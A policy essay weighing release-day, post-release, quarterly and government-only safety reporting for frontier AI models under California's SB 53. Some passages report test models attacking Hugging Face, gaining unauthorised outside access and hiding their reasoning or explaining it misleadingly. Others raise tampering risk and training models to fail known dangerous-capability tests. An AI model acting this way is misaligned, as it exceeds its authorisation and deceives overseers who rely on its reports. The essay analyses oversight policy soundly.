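A earns more by staying silent whatever B does. It earns 120 instead of 100 if B publishes, and 80 instead of 50 if B does not. B faces the same choice, so both stay silent and earn 80 each, although they would have earned 100 each if both published. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

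A law can change the outcome by fining companies that stay silent. Its effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The next table shows a silent company's profits after subtracting that penalty.

| Expected penalty | Profit from silence if the rival publishes (publishing earns 100) | Profit from silence if the rival is silent (publishing earns 50) | Result |
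|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 80 | Both stay silent |
| 1 | 119 | 79 | Both stay silent |
| 25 | 95 | 55 | Both publish or both stay silent, depending on what each expects of the other |
| 35 | 85 | 45 | Both publish |

An expected penalty below $20 million doesn't change what either company does. Between $20 million and $30 million, each company does best by copying the other, so a law might work if everyone believed it would. Above $30 million, each company does better by publishing, regardless of what its rival does. If the companies thought they had a one-in-five chance of paying, the fine would have to be more than $150 million to pass that threshold.

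California's maximum fine of $1 million is far too low in this example. Staying silent may cost a company more than the table assumes, because a company known to have broken the law could also lose customers or staff. Candour may also cost less than the table assumes, at least for some companies. Anthropic, for example, has published long reports on release day without the threat of a fine.

The companies' lobbying offers a little evidence about what they would actually earn if everyone published. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic supported SB 53, which makes sense for a company that already publishes and would like its rivals to do the same. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill. Their members may doubt that they would earn more under a common rule. If they are right, the rule could still protect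 the public, but at the industry's expense.

Senator Wiener wanted SB 53 to "establish a level playing field". Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety because published and verified reports make it obvious who is cutting corners. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who signed the letter to Google DeepMind, warned of "a dangerous race" to deploy powerful AI without proper safeguards if leading companies treat their commitments as optional.

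Any common deadline with a large enough penalty would solve the problem in the table, including one 30 days after release. Release day has one advantage, because under a 30-day rule a company that published on the first day would still face critics alone during the most important month of its launch. Every company would therefore have a reason to wait, and publishing on day 30 would become normal.

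### Why the clock should start at the preview

The British lawmakers argued that if anyone on the internet can use a model, its developer has deployed it "in every meaningful sense", even if the developer calls it a preview. They were answering Google, whose head of product for Gemini had told the news site TechCrunch that the company had published no model card because it considered the release "experimental".

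Most of the reasons for a release-day deadline apply as soon as a public preview opens. People face the risks once they can use the model, and by then the company has the users and attention it wanted. The company also chooses how to label the release, and it can change the label without any change in the risk. According to PauseAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro was essentially the same model when Google moved it from "experimental" to "preview" in April 2025.

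A preview open to everyone exposes the public as much as a finished product would, so it should come with a full report too. SB 53 already exempts trials held mainly for evaluation, which weakens the objection developers might raise that a report for each preview would discourage useful testing.

### Tobacco and oil

Bommasani and colleagues support their case with two industries that knew more about their products' dangers than they admitted. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research. But they stressed uncertainty in public and funded research organisations that would call for further studies. What they knew became public largely through lawsuits, which the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general in 1998. The companies paid an estimated $200 billion or more over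 the next 25 years.

Oil companies did something similar with climate research. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and possible melting of the ice caps. An engineer later warned the institute's task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. Six months after that warning, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the danger.

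As in these cases, AI developers know the most about their products, and everyone else depends on what they disclose. The Assembly committee compared AI with tobacco when explaining why SB 53 requires reports at deployment. But Bommasani and colleagues say they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives, and note that many have published safety frameworks. Some commenters on their draft went further, arguing that companies that publish system cards and invite outside testing are already far more cooperative than the tobacco and oil companies were.

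The cases support a duty to publish much better than they support a particular date. Tobacco and oil companies misled the public for decades, while the Gemini dispute concerned a three-week delay. The history of cigarette warnings suggests that timing can matter less than content. From 1966 every American packet carried a warning, so smokers had it when they bought cigarettes. Bommasani and colleagues still think the warning failed smokers, because it was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and the companies had lobbied to keep it that short.

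### A report does not stop a release

The weakest part of the case is the assumption that informing the public will protect it. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but SB 53 contains no such ban. A company could publish a report admitting a serious danger, release the model in the same minute, and still meet the deadline. Nobody outside the company would have had time to read the report before the release. If the aim is to let people decide before they are at risk, the deadline should be some days before release. SB 53 allows companies to publish that early but does not require it.

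The successful regulations that Bommasani and colleagues describe went beyond disclosure and set conditions for the product itself. Pesticide regulators assess a product's safety and can restrict its use, building codes set the dimensions of a staircase, and federal law has required seat belts in new American cars since 1968.

Supporters of a release-day deadline can reply that it works before release, by deterrence. Managers who know that the public will read the results on launch day have a reason to fix a problem first or to postpone. SB 53 strengthens this effect where a company's framework promises not to release a model above some threshold without certain safeguards, because a report showing that the company did so would be evidence against it. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it as long as it publishes the change, and even a clear breach leads only to a fine afterward.

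Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency alone neither prevents harm nor compensates anyone for it. The campaigners do not regard it as enough either. When PauseAI (2025) called a protest outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters that June, it asked for timely reports as an immediate step, but its ultimate goal was a moratorium on frontier AI development until developers can ensure that advanced systems will be safe.

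## The case for a deadline after release or a regular schedule

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wants companies to disclose more about their models but thinks release day is the wrong deadline. In 2025 he argued for public reports every quarter or, as a second choice, within about a month of each release. He objects to a release-day deadline partly because of the quality of rushed work and partly because of where he thinks the danger lies.

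### Work that holds up a launch

AI companies hurry to launch their models, and a launch is already complicated. Greenblatt expects that if a company can't launch until it has finished a report, managers will press the staff to finish on time, even if the report is worse as a result. The safety researchers who write the report will also work less efficiently, because they have to write it in a short period.

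Supporters of a release-day deadline count on the same pressure. Greenblatt agrees that the company will finish its report but doubts it will be any good.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, at first required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company finished one round in 2024 three days late. It used the extra time to improve elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, and believed this made the tests better. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

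This supports Greenblatt's point about rushing but counts somewhat against his preferred remedy, because the deadline Anthropic found too tight came every three months, regardless of launches. A regular schedule probably puts less pressure on staff than a launch deadline, since a company loses no sales by missing it by three days, but that may also make it easier to miss.

### Models that only the company uses

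Greenblatt thinks most of the risk from AI comes from internal deployment, at least until AI has large effects on the economy or visibly drives a military build-up. By launch day, a company's staff have probably been using the model for some time, and thieves could already have stolen its weights, so a report published that day comes too late for those risks. He also worries that if every requirement depends on release, companies and regulators will start to act as though a model is safe until customers can use it.

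A release-based rule also never requires a report on a model that the company never releases. Greenblatt considers this most serious if a company's internal models are far better than its public ones, for example by more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate. Secrecy or AI systems that speed up AI research could create such a gap.

Events in 2026 have strengthened this part of the argument. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* recounts that, during testing, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. The victims were outsiders, but a rule triggered by a model's launch did not affect when the companies disclosed the incidents.

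In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish its assessment of a model it releases, but not of one it withholds as unreliable.

Two months later, the news site Axios interviewed more than two dozen people who knew about internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), employees said that the companies' next models were better than any released system at mathematics, science and AI research but harder to control in internal tests, and that some might never reach the public. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations of it. Anthropic told Axios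 that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. The companies confirmed only specific precautions, such as delays to training. The employees' accounts are hard to verify, and rules that require a report only at release give the public no document to check them against.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep pace with development. During the pause, a release-based rule will require no reports on Anthropic's newest models unless the company gives selected outsiders access to them. A quarterly rule would still require reports on those models.

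### What Greenblatt would require instead

Greenblatt prefers quarterly reports, but he also considers a deadline about a month after release much better than one on release day. The later deadline gives staff time to write without delaying the launch, but it misses models that a company never releases. Quarterly reports can cover those models if the rule requires it.

He would therefore add a provision for internal models. A company would have to describe a model in its next quarterly report if the model was clearly more capable than the company's public ones and staff had used it for longer than a set period. The rule could apply only above some absolute level of capability, to limit the burden on companies. It could also let a company wait a few months before publishing, so that it had time to decide what to disclose and could avoid revealing its next product.

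A simpler rule would require companies to publish the report before their staff start using a model. It would fit Greenblatt's view of the risks better than any of his own proposals, because the report would come before the danger. He rejects it for now, mainly because it would make the rush worse: the report would hold up the company's research as well as the launch. Training and internal use are also becoming more complicated, which makes it harder to define when internal deployment begins. And companies would resist having to describe models they haven't released, especially if their competitors did not have to. He expects less resistance to a rule limited to the few internal models that are far ahead of the public ones.

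Greenblatt predicts that legislators and companies will keep adding requirements to the release process anyway, because extending the existing pre-release tests and model cards is easier than setting up something new. He isn't sure this would be a mistake, because rushed reports might be better than none if a separate reporting process proved too hard to establish.

### Relying on results from an earlier model

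Under either of Greenblatt's schedules, people use a new model before they can read about it, and until then they have to rely on the last report, which describes an older model. He accepts this on two conditions. Progress must be slow and continuous enough for the older model's results to be a fair guide to the new one. The company's safeguards must also be strong enough for any model it has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally six. If AI began to automate AI research and progress became much faster, no company could keep its safeguards that far ahead, and reports would have to be more frequent.

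The industry probably does not meet these conditions. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a measured safety margin, or "6x scaling buffer", to keep test results valid while the company scaled up its models sixfold. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but noted that it might need numerical predictions later.

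Progress has since been less smooth. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic in August 2026 described an unreleased model it called Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview, an earlier model that could find severe software vulnerabilities automatically. A report on Mythos Preview's predecessor would probably have been a poor guide to Mythos Preview's cybersecurity abilities, while a report on Mythos 5 might be a reasonably good guide to Model 2. A company can't be sure in advance how large the next step will be, so a regular schedule needs an exception for large jumps.

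### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's own schedule has such an exception. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, whatever it has released. Each report describes the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every public model, along with any internal model that Anthropic thinks could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report, either from serious misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research. Internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research are always included.

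Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. That period starts when Anthropic determines that the risks are greater, so a company that was slow to decide this would get more time to publish.

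A Risk Report has much in common with a system card, but Anthropic must also use it to assess the company's overall position and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic must also look back, reporting noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from what it said in the previous report and reconsidering decisions it made between reports to use models internally. A report written for launch day can't include this review for a new model, because the company has no experience yet of offering that model to the public.

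The second report, Anthropic's scheduled *Risk Report* (2026) for August, revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported on the day. Staff were using Model 2 heavily to write software and automate engineering, and Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media. A rule triggered by release would not have required Anthropic to tell the public about Model 2 at that point.

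Anthropic disclosed failures in its own safeguards, partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that no rival has published anything comparable.

Anthropic has kept to its schedule so far, though only one interval between reports has passed. It published the first report in February 2026 as part of the policy's third version, which took effect on 24 February. The second came out on 14 August, shortly before the six-month limit. The next is due by mid-February 2027.

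The August report's coverage date was 15 July, 30 days before publication, the longest gap the policy allows. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. He also had to guess whether Anthropic had not released Model 2 because it built the model for internal tasks or because it thought the model too dangerous to sell.

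Outsiders have checked only some of this. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and published its findings on 8 May, about ten weeks after the report. METR then updated its review to cover changes Anthropic planned to make to the public version. TNW found that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it. The research organisation GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but points out that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*).

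A company on a regular schedule also can't report what it hasn't noticed. Rep. Casar's office wrote in a letter to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the earliest of its test incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. A quarterly report at the end of June would have left it out. Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI's prompt disclosure seems to have done more to uncover the incident than a schedule would have.

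### California's quarterly summaries

SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk go to the state in confidence, so they don't enable the public scrutiny that Greenblatt wants. The Act also requires a summary of "any assessment" of these risks but doesn't say how often a company must assess them, so a company that does no assessment in a quarter might have nothing to summarise.

Outsiders may never learn how well this works, because they may not find out how many internal-use summaries the Office of Emergency Services received or whether any were late. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Act in a database of AI laws. The Act doesn't require a similar report on the summaries.

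A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would likewise require public reports by release day and confidential reporting on internal use, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. This is consistent with Greenblatt's point that internal use needs its own reporting, but the public wouldn't be able to read those reports.

### What a delay costs

A later deadline may produce a better report, but people use the model without one in the meantime. One way to judge how much the delay matters is to compare it with how long a model remains the most capable. Epoch AI found that the median model to lead its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, held the lead for 49 days.

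With a 30-day deadline, the report is due 30 days into the 49-day lead, when 61% of it has passed. Under a quarterly rule, the average wait is half a quarter, or about 45.6 days, which is 93% of the lead.

| Report due | Days after release | Share of a 49-day lead already over |
|---|---|---|
| Release day | 0 | 0% |
| 30 days after release | 30 | 61% |
| End of the quarter, average wait | 45.6 | 93% |
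| End of the quarter, longest wait | 91 | 100% |
| Every six months, average wait | 91 | 100% |

The 93% figure assumes that a model has exactly the average wait, so it overstates the average loss under a quarterly rule. A company that launches at a random point in the quarter has a 46% chance of waiting longer than 49 days, and then the whole lead passes without a report. In the other 54% of cases, the report comes during the lead, on average halfway through. The average loss is therefore 46% plus half of 54%, or about 73% of the lead. That is still worse than the 61% lost under a 30-day rule, and a company that wanted to delay scrutiny could launch just after a quarter began.

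Anthropic's schedule would allow an even longer wait if it were the only rule. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, 18 days after the August Risk Report. Without a system card or a separate analysis, readers might have had to wait more than five months, until mid-February, for a report on the model.

The length of a model's lead on an index is only a rough measure. People keep using a model after a competitor overtakes it, so a late report still has some value, and a model that never leads can be dangerous too. Seven weeks is also the median, so about half of the leading models led for less time, and a 30-day wait took up a larger share of their lead.

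Greenblatt could object that the calculation counts from the wrong day. If staff use a model for 60 days before launch, as in the hypothetical timeline at the beginning, a report on release day is already 60 days late for the risks of internal use. Exposure to the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons probably increases most when the public gets access, but exposure to sabotage by the model inside the company, or to theft of its weights, starts much earlier. The best date therefore depends on which danger the report is about.

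If a report is due after launch, the company also no longer has to publish it in order to release the model. A schedule would need penalties to replace that pressure, preferably ones that grow with each day of delay.

### A short report at release and a full one later

A hybrid rule would require a short report on release day and a full one by a fixed date afterwards. The short report would contain what people need to take precautions and the conclusions behind the company's decision to launch: how dangerous it judged the model to be in each category, which tests it ran and when, which safeguards were in place, and any serious problem it had not solved. The full report would add the methods, detailed results and outside reviewers' comments. Regular reports could cover models that only the company uses.

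The EU Code of Practice already allows something similar for reports to officials. A developer can submit an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to deliver the full one. Anthropic has voluntarily tried a similar approach with a public report. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it stated that it had prepared a separate report on sabotage risk and would publish it "shortly after the launch". It did so on 10 February 2026, within days of the launch. This shows that a company can publish part of its reporting at launch and the rest soon after, but it is an easy case because Anthropic had already prepared the second report by launch.

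METR's review is a better example of what a later deadline might allow. A careful outside assessment took about ten weeks after publication and led to changes in the report. Few companies would delay a launch that long for a reviewer, so reports under a release-day rule alone will tend to lack this kind of review. Even a 30-day deadline would be tight. Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, so reviewers would need a draft by launch day.

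A company could abuse the hybrid by putting the good news in the short report and saving the rest for later, when fewer people are paying attention. The rule could prevent some of this by requiring the short report to give the outcome of every dangerous-capability evaluation finished by release, even if the details came later. The full report would also need its own deadline and fine, since the release could no longer be delayed to enforce it.

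## The case for reporting to government instead of the public

Anyone can read a public report, including people who want to misuse the model, whether it is published on release day or at the end of the quarter. Companies could instead send their full results to a regulator or a government testing institute, and give the public only a summary or nothing.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, warned of "information and attention hazards" in reports on biological risk in its March 2025 *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. An information hazard is knowledge that would itself help someone do harm. An attention hazard arises when a report leads someone to an idea they had not thought of or had not taken seriously.

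### What an attacker could learn

The capability results show which dangerous tasks a model can do. Attackers could find out some of this by trying a public model, but its filters would hinder them. Developers often test a version without those protections, so an attacker can learn from the report what the model could do without them and whether they are worth trying to bypass. Someone who compared several companies' reports could also pick the most useful model.

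The section on safeguards could help an attacker more directly. If a developer wrote that its filters caught nearly every dangerous request on one subject but missed a third of them on another, an attacker would know which subject to target. Ordinary readers could do little with that detail except avoid the product.

Publishing a description of the tests carries two risks. A question about weapons, printed with a good answer, may contain hazardous knowledge. Developers could also train later models to the test, either deliberately or because the published questions end up in the training data. Unlike on an ordinary benchmark, a low score on a dangerous-capability test is more convenient for the developer, who could teach a model to fail the known questions while it kept the underlying ability. The test would then no longer show whether the model had that ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin,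 Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that some companies have tried out several versions of a model to get better scores on particular benchmarks, and that something similar could happen with safety tests.

Hiding reports from the public would not fully solve that last problem, because a developer that wrote its own test already has the questions. The problem is a better argument for institutes to keep their own tests secret from developers.

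| Part of the report | What someone could gain from it | What a company could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Which dangerous tasks to attempt, and with which model | The overall risk level, general results and a comparison with human experts |
| Safeguards | Where the protection is weak | The kinds of safeguard in place and whether serious gaps remain, with details after a fix |
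| Test construction | Hazardous knowledge, or material for training a model to the test | The type of test, the number of questions, who graded the answers and a censored example |

It is hard to say how large the danger is. The Forum says only that published safety reports "may" increase the risk and gives no case in which one helped an attacker, so its argument depends on plausibility, not known harm. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the danger is small, because attackers have no reason to reveal what they have read.

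### What officials can receive

The EU Code of Practice shows how much more companies might give to officials than to the public. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies must send the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, unless national security law requires some. For each relevant evaluation, they must include five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs, and supply more if the office asks. Random selection makes it harder for companies to show only reassuring examples. They must also describe the limitations of their safeguards and outline their model development plans for the next six months, including how they expect capabilities to change.

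Few companies would willingly publish all of that, and the Code's public summary need contain only high-level results and descriptions of safeguards.

Officials can also do more with the information. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand access to a model or order its recall. A customer who learns about a weak filter can stop using the product, but the Commission can take it off the market for everyone.

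The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, can run their own tests instead of relying on a company's account. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes. Both institutes began as testing bodies, without the AI Office's power to punish a company. If a developer reported only to such an institute, experts would read the report but could not force the developer to fix anything.

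California's reason for keeping its internal-use summaries confidential was also security. In the final text of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature explained that such assessments might contain information that could threaten public safety if disclosed. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know" and protect the reports from intruders. These precautions are sensible because an office that holds every large developer's confidential reports is an attractive target for spies. But security may not have been the only motive, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists confidentiality among several changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

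### Leaving out the dangerous details

A company can publish part of a report and restrict access to the rest. The Forum divides a report on biological risk into three tiers. The public tier includes the research question, the general method, the expertise of any human participants, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted researchers, other developers and government agencies can also see detailed threat scenarios and a fuller analysis. Only those responsible for dealing with a risk, such as the developer and sometimes the government, should learn about a specific weakness that attackers could exploit.

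SB 53 requires large developers to provide only summaries of their risk assessments and the results of those assessments. Most of this information would fit in the Forum's public tier, so the industry's own guidelines mainly support editing reports.

But the Forum makes an exception when tests show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Researchers may then choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall risk level. Some experts also want greater openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since there is less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. Both suggestions are reasonable, but together they would give the public the least detail about the most dangerous models.

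STREAM, a reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, offers a way to reduce that problem. It is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which they refined with comments from 23 outside experts. A developer can leave hazardous details out of the public report without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party, such as an AI institute, and includes that party's statement about them in the report.

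In one example, a test question about biological weapons has the pathogen's name and the substance of the answer blacked out. Readers can still see what kind of task it was, roughly how long the answer was, and that the question was about average in difficulty for the test. In another, a developer declares before testing that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. Readers can judge that reasoning without seeing any of the questions.

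STREAM's first version does not fully cover trials with human participants or experts' attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and does not cover cybersecurity. It also grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test could earn full marks if the developer described it well. The outside party's statement is useful only if that party examined the missing material carefully and was free to criticise it.

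#### What SB 53 lets a company remove

SB 53 allows a developer to redact a published document where this is necessary for one of five reasons:

- to protect its trade secrets
- to protect its cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect the national security of the United States
- to comply with federal or state law

The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the removed text for five years. A company could remove the details of a weak filter and write that it had withheld one finding about safeguards for reasons of public safety. Readers would then know that something was missing, which they would not if the company had left the subject out.

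These rules answer much of the security objection, but they rely heavily on the company's judgement. The Act does not require anyone outside the company to review a redaction, or require the company to send the full text to the state. According to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), the first version of New York's RAISE Act to pass the legislature would have gone further by making developers show officials their unredacted safety protocols on request. Martinez (2025) points out that California's permission to redact applies only to documents that a company publishes. A developer therefore cannot rely on it when reporting to the state, but the internal-use reports it must send the state are only summaries.

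ZwillGen, a law firm, advises companies not to redact so much that their disclosures lose their value. A company that ignored this advice might break the law, since the Act allows only necessary redactions. But the Attorney General would have trouble proving a violation without seeing the redacted text.

### The Mythos Preview card

In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview while refusing to sell the model. The card was Anthropic's first for a model it had not released commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic gave access to a consortium that included Amazon Web Services so that members could find and fix weaknesses in their software.

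The card included the kind of result that worries supporters of confidential reporting. *Overview*, a set of independent notes on the card, reports that in a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. It attributes the restricted release to these abilities, not to any requirement in Anthropic's safety policy. The published figures gave software companies outside the consortium a warning that much stronger attacks might be coming.

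This was a fairly easy case, because most attackers could not use the model the card described. The card may have made the model's weights more tempting to steal, but it did not help anyone misuse a public product. That had changed by 9 June, when Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch of Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Anyone who had read the April card already had a good idea of which capabilities those safeguards were meant to block.

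Anthropic published a card for that release too, covering both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. The company had now decided twice that it could describe abilities it considered too dangerous to offer to everyone. Its decisions are some evidence that publishing was safe, since it knew the details it was leaving out. But Anthropic was not a neutral judge of the risk, because a long document about a model too powerful to sell is also good advertising.

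### Secrecy with an end date

Software companies have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw tells the software's maker privately and agrees to wait, often for 90 days, before publishing. The maker gets time to repair the flaw, and the deadline stops it from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely.

The Forum suggests something similar for AI. Companies could share the details of a model's weakness more widely once they had fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. The EU Code sets a shorter period for independent evaluators who test a model after its release. A company must let them publish their findings within 30 business days (about six weeks), unless a greater systemic risk justifies a longer delay.

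The median leading model keeps its lead for less than a seventh of a year, so details published after twelve months might come out when few people still used the model. Publishing after six weeks would usually be soon enough for the findings to affect how people used it.

The comparison with software works best for safeguards. Once a company has repaired a filter, describing the old weakness is much less dangerous. Waiting would not make publication safe for an open-weight model, because copies already downloaded keep the weakness. Dangerous capabilities don't fit the comparison well either, because a company can't remove a model's ability to help with a weapon without changing the model. Information about that ability does become less sensitive once stronger models are public. Secrecy about test questions can naturally end when the developer stops using the test, unless the questions are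 themselves hazardous.

SB 53 never requires a company to publish redacted text, even if the reason for removing it disappears after a month. Legislators could require companies to review each redaction after a fixed period and publish whatever is no longer dangerous.

### What the public would lose

If only officials see the reports, the public can't check whether those officials read them, missed an obvious problem or accepted a risk that most people would reject. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Both companies misled people about safety while regulators supervised their industries.

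AI regulators also have to recruit from a small group of experts. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to carrying out SB 53, says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. The guide's list of contributors shows how closely connected the field is. Since working on the guide, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. Such moves are normal and need not affect anyone's judgement, but they give the public a reason to want to see the evidence for itself.

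Researchers would also lose the chance to find errors, though they currently use that chance less than supporters of publication might hope. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published benchmark results and found that 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had scores from only one organisation. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting that others would need to repeat the test.

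But where several organisations reported results on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A regulator that received only the developer's figure would not know that others had obtained a different one, unless it repeated the test itself. These results come from benchmarks of all kinds, so the rate of disagreement may differ for dangerous-capability tests. Those tests are harder for outsiders to repeat, partly because developers keep many of the questions private.

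A confidential report also stays with the government that receives it. The AI Office may learn that a model can help attack hospital software, but a hospital in Brazil will not, and neither will the Brazilian government unless the Europeans pass on the warning. Most countries have no institute with which developers share their results, so the public report may be the only one they see.

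## The case for leaving publication voluntary

A requirement to report only to officials is still a legal duty. Some companies, trade groups and investors would prefer no new duty, or as light a one as possible. Most of them would have to comply with a reporting law or own shares in companies that would. This self-interest does not make their arguments wrong, but it is a reason to check them.

Safety reports became normal without a law, which is the best starting point for the case against a mandate. In its letter supporting SB 53, which the California Assembly's privacy committee reproduced, Anthropic described the bill as formalising what it and many other leading developers already did. An opponent could reply that a mandate would then add legal risk and paperwork but little information. But Anthropic argued that competition could tempt companies to disclose less as their models became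 more powerful, which is the collective-action argument for a common rule. Opponents therefore also have to show that a mandate would do harm.

### What rivals could learn

Competitors can learn from a safety report how capable a model is, how its developer tests it and perhaps what the developer plans next. Some of this may be a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets, but they have to justify each redaction. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, told the Assembly that it would be better not to require such information in the first place.

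A publication requirement may also help foreign competitors. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer warned Governor Newsom that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit from rules that burdened their American rivals (Lehane, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't depend on nationality, but California would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

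The danger that a safety report will help competitors seems small once the model is on sale. Competitors can try the model themselves on release day, and SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, not training methods or data. Lehane gave no example of a safety report that had helped a competitor.

A lawsuit over another California law, AB 2013, has tested a stronger version of the trade-secret claim. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which is more central to how they build a model. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, argued that the law "hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In March 2026 a federal judge accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found that xAI was unlikely to win because it had described its secrets only in general,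 abstract terms, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). A company with a more specific complaint might do better, though a summary of safety tests would probably reveal fewer secrets than a summary of training data.

The objection is much stronger against public reports on unreleased models. When Anthropic revealed its internal Model 2 in August 2026, competitors learned something they could not have learned by buying access. A law requiring such disclosures every quarter would give rivals a regular view of each company's progress. Delaying publication by a few months, as Greenblatt suggests, would reduce that problem, and California avoids it by keeping its internal-use summaries confidential.

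### Cost, delay and small companies

Lehane also warned against a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". The act requires environmental reviews of many building projects, and its critics blame it for long delays. Developers release models often, so even a modest report could become a frequent obstacle.

Neither Lehane nor the Business Software Alliance's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a letter opposing the bill, estimated what compliance would cost. The same cost would be a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. In a hypothetical case where each report costs $1 million, a company that releases six models a year would spend $6 million. That is 1.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but 0.01% for one with $60 billion.

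SB 53 deals with most of this problem by exempting smaller companies from its expensive requirements. When the Business Software Alliance wrote its letter in August 2025, the bill applied to developers with more than $100 million in revenue. Legislators raised the threshold to $500 million the next month. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that about five to eight companies exceed it. Smaller developers must still publish basic facts, which should take only a few hours to prepare.

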